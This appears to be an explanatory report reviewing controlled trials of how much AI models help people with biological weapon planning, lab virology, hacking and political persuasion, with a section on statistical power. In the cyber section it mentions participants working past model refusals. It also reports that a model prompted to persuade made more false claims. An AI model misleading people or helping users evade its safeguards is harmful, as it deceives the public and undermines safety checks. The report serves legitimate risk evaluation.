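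*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard. It requires randomisation for any causal claim and treats usage logs and surveys as evidence of association only. Applied generally, this rule would exclude the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but it is sensible for smaller effects. Suppose that 40 percent of heavy chatbot users are lonely, compared with 25 percent of other people, and that loneliness triples the rate of depression. Heavy users would then have a 20 percent higher rate of depression than other people even if chatbots had no effect on mood.

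## Whether test scores predict what people can do: trials in biology

The best models outscore virologists on written tests, but someone who wants to do harm still has to apply the answers. Researchers have tested how much models help by having people write plans, answer difficult questions or do harmless laboratory work, with and without a model. Models from 2025 and 2026 helped substantially with the plans and the questions. In the one large laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made little measurable difference.

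### Written plans

The earliest controlled studies found little benefit from using a language model. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which 36 people planned attacks, using either one of two language models or only the internet. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model were slightly worse and those made with the other were slightly better, but neither difference was significant. The models refused some requests, so the study may have understated what the models could do.

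OpenAI's January 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, was larger. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some people in each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

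Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that models had improved substantially since RAND's 2023 experiment. Anthropic's own trials gave different results. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

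| Group | Average score | Ratio to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for the averages of Opus 4 and the comparison group. Those two ranges do not overlap, but the range for Sonnet 4 overlaps both.

The percentages measure the quality of a plan, not its chance of working. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error, so the ratio of 2.53 doesn't mean that Opus 4 made anyone two and a half times as likely to succeed. The comparison group's score also limits the ratio. That group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, below the ratio of 5 that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

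Few companies were running trials of this kind. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed this one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, though it evidently left out OpenAI's older study.

The UK AI Security Institute used a measure closer to success, whether a written laboratory protocol was feasible. It reported in December 2025 that non-experts who used leading models to write protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the matching ratio of success rates. If 10 percent of people without a model had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34 percent with one, or 3.4 times the success rate. If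 the rate without a model had been 40 percent, the rate with one would be about 76 percent, less than twice as high.

Anthropic later gave people with doctorates in biology a harder task, writing a full protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. In Anthropic's late 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with the model averaged 67 percent of the available points, 1.97 times the score of those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic compared 12 biologists using Claude Mythos Preview with 6 using only the internet, and those with the model again wrote significantly better protocols.

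The graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 contained 5.8 on average, though a later Anthropic document gives 5.6. Those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the best of them still had two. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

Comparing successive models is risky in trials this small. Opus 4.6 came out after Opus 4.5, yet its users averaged 6.6 critical failures, but they also had three days to finish instead of four.

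Removing errors from a protocol may barely improve its chance of working until few errors remain. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.3 per protocol would leave about 1 protocol in 140 with no critical failure, and an average of 1.8 would leave about 1 in 7. Real errors are not independent, and a skilled person might notice some of them in the lab. But scores for plans could still climb steadily for several model generations while the number of workable plans stayed near zero, and then that number could rise quickly.

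Anthropic also gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. It calls this an uplift trial too, but describes no comparison group. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

### Test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on questions and computer tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants could consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. In the other, they had the ordinary internet but no models. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47, who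 had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, each stayed in one.

The main reported result was that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is again a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a factor of 3.4. Novices with models did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight test sets. On three of the four test sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, for example, novices scored 41 percent with models and 10 percent without, while the experts scored 31 percent.

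The exception was a long virus-design task, on which novices scored 53 percent with models and 58 percent without. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. This suggests that part of the models' benefit on the other tasks came from helping novices find the right information. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

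On most of the tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent alone, novices with models scored 25 percent, and experts scored 33 percent. The pattern was the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. Refusals do not explain the novices' lower scores, since about 90 percent of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

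Novices clearly beat the models on one test set, a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 28 percent against the best model's 21 percent. Some participants had found these questions posted in full online, so the novices' advantage may not be real.

A model can help most easily on a written test, because it can do the whole task and the user only has to copy the answer. The trial is therefore weak evidence about work that the model cannot do for its user. Zhang and colleagues call whether the results transfer to physical laboratories an urgent open question.

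### Laboratory work

Only a few studies have compared people working with and without a model in a real laboratory. Anthropic's eight-person pilot found no sign that Claude helped, but its tasks were too easy to show much.

In the small Los Alamos pilot described earlier, the advantage of the group with o1 arose almost entirely on the second of the three days. All five people with the model and four of the five without it passed the first day. On the second day, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining without it. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. When those who had failed tried again, one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the group with the model to four of five. The paper reports three of five for the comparison group, but its own counts add up to two.

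Romero-Severson and colleagues treat their results as a lesson in how to design such studies. Experts helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a question to the model, so the pilot did not measure what people could do without expert help. An earlier version of the study used a form of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but some participants said that its long answers slowed them down.

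Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in August. The companies' safety filters were switched off.

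The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

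The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
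| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. The risk ratio is 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio considerably.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days earlier than people without them and needed fewer attempts. Their success rate was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers counted everyone (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80 percent with models and 62.5 percent without (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and those who stayed may differ between the two groups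 in ways that random assignment would otherwise have evened out.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, people with AI models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without them (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The probability that AI models help at all is about 85 percent. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but an effect as large as the one on test questions looks unlikely for AI models of that generation.

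They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without them on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempt each task's steps in sequence, so a group that gets more people through the first step will often stay ahead in the later ones. A separate analysis of how far people progressed put the probability that models helped between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

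### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. They expected 27 percent of the novices with models to succeed, or about 21 of 77, but only 4 did. They expected 12 percent of the internet-only group to succeed, or about 9 of 76, and 5 did.

The forecast for people without models was high, but not implausible. If their true rate had been 12 percent, five or fewer would have succeeded about one time in ten. With models, four or fewer successes would happen only about once in a million trials if the true rate had been 27 percent. The forecasters' main error was therefore to overestimate what novices could do with a model.

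The forecast can be wrong in this way even if models substantially multiply a small chance of success. The predicted ratio between the groups, 27 to 12 or 2.25, is still inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial does contradict the idea that models available in mid-2025 would enable a quarter of novices to complete this work in eight weeks.

The researchers had been even more optimistic. They had chosen the size of the trial by assuming that 40 percent of people with models and 19 percent of people without them would succeed. Experts who know that a model has outscored them on a test may find it hard to imagine how an untrained person would use it.

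### Why the laboratory results fell short of the scores

Part of the loss occurs before laboratory work begins. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models usually did worse than the models alone, even though they only had to submit written answers. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to beginners' trouble judging answers and asking follow-up questions. Test questions that experts write in technical language hide this difficulty because no novice has to work out what to ask.

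The models also gave bad advice on the DNA task, often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues had found that on a related computer task, novices designing DNA fragments scored 78 percent with models and 17 percent without. The comparison is rough because those novices had programming experience and the two tasks were not identical, but the large gain on the computer task did not appear in the lab.

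A more obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. This has some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models also came to think the models helped them less, while people without them came to think models would have helped more.

But lack of practical skill does not explain the pattern across tasks very well. More than half of the people without models managed cell culture, which specialists had expected to be hard for beginners because it requires keeping samples sterile and judging the health of cells by eye. It was also the task on which models helped most clearly. The hardest steps were assembling DNA and producing the virus. At least for the DNA, much of the difficulty was choosing the right materials and sequences, which is the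 sort of problem a better model could solve.

Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, on three computer-based biology tasks. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three experiments, a laboratory robot following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly. Someone with such a robot would need less manual skill, but they would have to obtain, set up and supply the robot.

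People in the Active Site trial may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using language models and sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent of them never uploaded a picture of their work. However, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. In contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but it gives no numbers and no result for a comparison group.

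Neither of these findings shows whether more use helps. People who are struggling ask more questions, which makes heavy use look unhelpful, but people determined to succeed may also ask more, which would have the opposite effect. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some participants to much more thorough training.

Finally, eight weeks may have been too short for the benefit to show up in completed work. People with models had progressed further at nearly every step, so more of them might have finished with extra time, but they might equally have got stuck at the same late stages as everyone else.

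The work was easier for both groups than it would be for a lone attacker in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask another person for help. These conditions affect the success rates more obviously than they affect the difference between the groups. Nobody knows how large that difference would be for someone who also had to set up the laboratory.

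The trial gives good reason not to estimate laboratory uplift directly from a high test score. But it covers only one generation of models and one kind of user, so it doesn't provide a better way to make that estimate. Models released in 2026 score much higher on virology questions, and they may make fewer of the errors that hindered people assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

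### Whether trials should test trained people instead

Some researchers object that novices are the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, says that people with a degree in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. Biology graduates also start with a better chance of completing dangerous work, so even a small improvement could matter.

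Suppose that 1,000 novices and 20 trained people attempt the same harmful task, and that without a model, 1 in 1,000 novices and 1 in 10 trained people succeed.

| | Novices | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Expected successes without a model | 1 | 2 |
| Expected successes if a model raises the rate by half | 1.5 | 3 |
| Additional successes | 0.5 | 1 |

Trained people make only 2 percent of the attempts but account for two-thirds of the additional successes. They would still account for half if the model raised their success rate by only a quarter. A trial on novices could show almost no completed work in either group and miss most of the danger.

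There is little direct evidence that trained people gain more. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study improved by more than the students, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Anthropic's ratio was 1.97 for biologists with Opus 4.5, compared with 2.53 for the people in its first planning trial, who had Opus 4. The assignments, models and time limits differed, so this doesn't show that trained people gain less. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience did not significantly change the effect of having a model on cell culture. But everyone in that trial was nearly a beginner, so it didn't test the effect of several years of training.

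Anthropic's tests with specialists support both sides. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to explore catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a few leading experts could provide. Several experts thought the model helped most on subjects its user knew least about. One cautioned that people may think so only because they can't spot errors outside their own field.

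The biologists' contribution may also be shrinking. In the protocol trial, Anthropic had Mythos Preview do the assignment five times with additional software tools and no biologist. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists using the model, and scored at least as well as the median biologist's. If models can supply most of what training adds to a written plan, the main advantage of trained people will be in the laboratory, where none of these trials tested them.

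Novices still matter because there are so many more of them. In the example, if the model raised novices' success rate by half, their 10,000 attempts would produce 5 additional successes, compared with 1 from the trained people. The argument for studying novices therefore depends on how many of them would ever try.

Testing both groups would be better than choosing between them. Active Site suggests extending its method to people at other skill levels, such as doctoral students. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people in an outside review of the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. The need is greater now that Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic says its judgement about whether Mythos 5 could help with entirely new weapons is much less clear than it was for earlier models. A trial that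 gave trained biologists current models and several months in a laboratory would test that judgement far better than another written plan.

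## Trials on cyberattacks and persuasion

In a trial of hacking, models from 2025 did little for novices, much as in the Active Site trial in biology. That is surprising if the biology result was due to the manual skill that laboratory work takes, since hacking happens entirely on a screen. Within months, newer AI agents had solved all of the hacking trial's challenges by themselves. Trials of persuasion find clear effects, but nobody knows what those effects do to elections.

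### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the hacking trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack sequences. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Half the participants could use leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

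Almost nobody finished the harder sequences, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

A real gain of 18 points would matter a great deal, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If each group had 40 novices and 30 percent of those without AI finished, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still, and data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams using AI agents gained a lot, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. However, the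 teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the figures come from Hack The Box, the company that ran the competition.

Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. In the Active Site trial, the companies' safety filters were off. The RAND result is therefore closer to what an ordinary customer would get from these models, and it may understate how much they could help an attacker who knew how to get past the safeguards.

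### Help in starting and help in carrying through

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each sequence. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the attack.

Help with the first step of an attack matters more when the later steps are easier. Suppose 100 novices attempt a five-step attack, and AI raises the number who pass the first step from 40 to 80. If 80 percent of the people who reach each later step pass it, the number who finish rises from about 16 to 33. If only 20 percent do, almost nobody finishes, with or without AI.

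Help with getting started could matter more outside a study than in one. Everyone in a trial has already agreed to try, whereas many people who are curious about hacking presumably give up before they attempt anything. A model that helps them start could increase the number of attacks. This may be why Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies focus on not enabling new would-be attackers.

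A trial can also understate how much AI helps with later steps. If AI gets weaker participants past the first step, the group with AI will contain more weak participants at the second. AI could then help at the second step without raising the pass rate there.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent for a series of challenges. The agent helped her early on by giving her an overview, structure and guidance. This fits RAND's finding, but the student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience running computer systems.

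### When the model does the whole job

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had solved all the same challenges. The researchers used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models with Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models write and run programs by themselves. Each challenge took less than an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. However, one model saved time by building on what another had already done to a target.

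Repeating the human trial with these agents would mostly measure whether people can install Claude Code. The original trial is still useful because it shows how people do without an agent. Nearly all of them failed the harder sequences, and the agents solved all of those sequences. A difference that large is convincing without random assignment, just as the benefit of parachutes is clear without a trial. When a model can do a whole task alone, a capability test combined with a record of how people manage without the model is good evidence of uplift on that task.

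These exercises are much weaker evidence about real attacks, because nobody defends the targets. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, and they want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond to it. Researchers could give AI to a randomly chosen group of those defenders, which would make human trials informative again.

Other measurements also show models quickly becoming more capable on their own. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability were doubling in length every 4.7 months, measured by the time a human expert needs, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would have grown about fourfold between August 2025, when the newest models in the RAND trial were current,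 and the trial's publication in May 2026. However, TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without people.

Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026, updated in October) found that every leading US provider it tested uses refusals, screening or special authorisation to restrict its models from carrying out attacks by themselves.

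As in biology, the main danger may come from experts rather than novices. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that agents will matter mainly because they relieve a shortage of experts. Suppose five experts can mount 60 attacks a year and 10 percent succeed, for 6 successes. With agents, the same five people mount 600 attacks and 5 percent succeed, for 30 successes. A trial that gave each participant one target would show that agents halved the success rate, but not that they increased the number of successful attacks fivefold. To detect that increase, researchers would have to compare the number of successful attacks by teams with and without agents, given the same staff and budget.

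### How persuasive models are, and compared with what

Trials of persuasion are much larger than those on biology or hacking, partly because researchers can safely measure the real outcome, a change of opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. People who talked with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation.

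Much of that effect doesn't require a conversation. Some participants instead read a 200-word argument written by a model. Talking with an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading its argument, so the argument alone had about 70 percent of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

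Trials can also compare a model with existing campaign material. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Americans to talk with a Claude model, watch a persuasive video or watch something unrelated. The chatbot and a three-minute video by a teacher were about equally persuasive on immigration. In a second experiment on three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

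*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including debaters and canvassers. The people argued by text, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The first two rows of the table come from the 2025 study and the rest from the 2026 one.

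| AI conversation compared with | AI's advantage (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No persuasive conversation | 11.8 |
| A 200-word text written by AI | 2.9 |
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, with AI slowed to human speed and length | 0.0 |

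The models' advantage may come from how much they wrote. As the last row shows, they replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The extra words let the models make many more factual claims, and conditions with more claims were more persuasive. This advantage may be smaller in real campaigns, which often use short messages. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos provides AI texting for campaigns, says in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the era of the long political text is over.

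### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college fees rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 of those points remained five weeks later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, contacting participants again after five to ten months. By then the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting change of 1.9 points is impressive for a conversation of about 14 minutes. But because most of the effect faded, a campaign would do best to reach voters shortly before they vote, or repeatedly, and these trials mostly measured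 the effect of a single conversation.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may be a poor proxy for what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and an email address on a separate website. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the two effects had practically no correlation (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

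One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Models changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who did. A study that measured only opinions would miss a model's ability to get existing supporters to act.

Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are real actions, but they take much less commitment than changing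 one's vote.

### What is known about votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real election candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. The 3.9-point shift doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of voters switched, because someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers Trump. The chatbots also largely didn't change how likely people were to vote, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*.

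In a real campaign, few people talk to the chatbot. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 in 110, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Chen and colleagues got a similar rate when they advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot.

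Taylor's easy win doesn't show that the texts helped. If 5 in every 100 people who replied changed their vote, the campaign gained about 500 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. An effect that small would also be almost impossible to detect by comparing everyone who got a text with a randomly chosen group who didn't. Researchers would need about 19 million voters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and Wisconsin has about 6 million people.

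A better trial would randomise only the people who reply, giving half of them a persuasive conversation and half a neutral one. About 1,600 people in each group would then be enough to detect a 5-point difference. Researchers would still have to ask people how they voted, because ballots are secret.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the real-world effect without such a trial. They calculated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that advertisements lose 99 percent of their effect outside a survey and that chatbots lose none, which they acknowledge may overstate what chatbots can do. The median expert they asked thought advertisements would keep 14 percent, which would lower the cost of a vote won with advertisements to about $7. Chen and colleagues also counted a changed opinion about a policy as a vote, although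 people can change their minds about immigration without changing which candidate they support.

Many voters consult chatbots without any campaign prompting them. In a survey by the AI Security Institute, 13 percent of eligible British voters said they had used one to look for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came closest to testing this kind of use in a trial. They randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital voter guide around the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot improved voters' answers to detailed questions, but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. It was designed to inform, so the study doesn't show what a chatbot built to persuade would do.

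A claim that AI harmed an election needs evidence about what the models told voters as well as how many votes they changed. Changing votes is not in itself a harm, since campaigns are supposed to persuade people, but the case for harm is stronger if the models mislead voters. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the later comparison with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

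## What a trial can and cannot detect

Several of the biology and hacking trials found no significant difference between people with a model and people without one. These trials may simply have had too few people, or too few successes, to reveal a real difference. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers can calculate it before they recruit anyone.

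### How many people a trial needs

Before the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to estimate that 18.8 percent of people without models and 40.4 percent of people with them would complete the core tasks. They wanted 90 percent power. They also chose a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and accepted a 5 percent chance of finding one if models made no difference. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

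n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, 1.645 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 1.282 from the 90 percent power. For the planned rates, this gives

8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.0467 ≈ 72

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 75, the team's figure. But only 6.6 percent of the people without models completed the core tasks, and the same calculation shows that the required numbers grow quickly when success is rare.

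| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,500 |

In all three rows, the model at least doubles the success rate. In the last row, though, a trial with 75 people per group would produce, on average, less than one additional success, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

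The planners overestimated how many people would complete the harder tasks without models. They assumed that 58.5 percent would assemble the DNA and 42 percent would produce the virus, but only 18 percent and 12 percent did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

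### What a non-significant result can rule out

The trial still provided good evidence against a very large effect. The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are hard to reconcile with a tripling of the success rate. The same counts give an interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points, far below the 21.6-point gain the team had planned for.

Whether a possible gain of 7 points is small enough to be reassuring depends on how many people would try to cause the harm. Anyone using a trial as evidence of safety should therefore decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. The upper end of the interval is much more useful for this than the p-value.

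Trials of this size can't rule out rare successes. If none of the 77 people with models had finished, the true success rate could still have been almost 4 percent.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A trial can find an effect that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or miss one that does. If a company restricts a harmless model because of a false alarm, it loses sales, and customers such as vaccine researchers lose a useful tool. If a company releases a dangerous model because a trial missed the effect, most of the harm falls on the victims of an attack, who may never have used the model.

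Researchers can reduce one error at the expense of the other by moving the significance threshold. These are the approximate figures for a trial with 75 people in each group:

| Threshold (chance of a false alarm if the model does nothing) | Chance of missing a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% | Chance of missing a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 37% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 62% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 30% |

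*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for the strictest of these thresholds, 0.005, for new causal claims about AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. If researchers tested 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 were real, with 90 percent power and a threshold of 0.05, they would find 90 real effects and 45 false ones, so a third of their discoveries would be wrong. At 0.005 they would find four or five false ones, but they would need about 1.7 times as many people to keep the same power.

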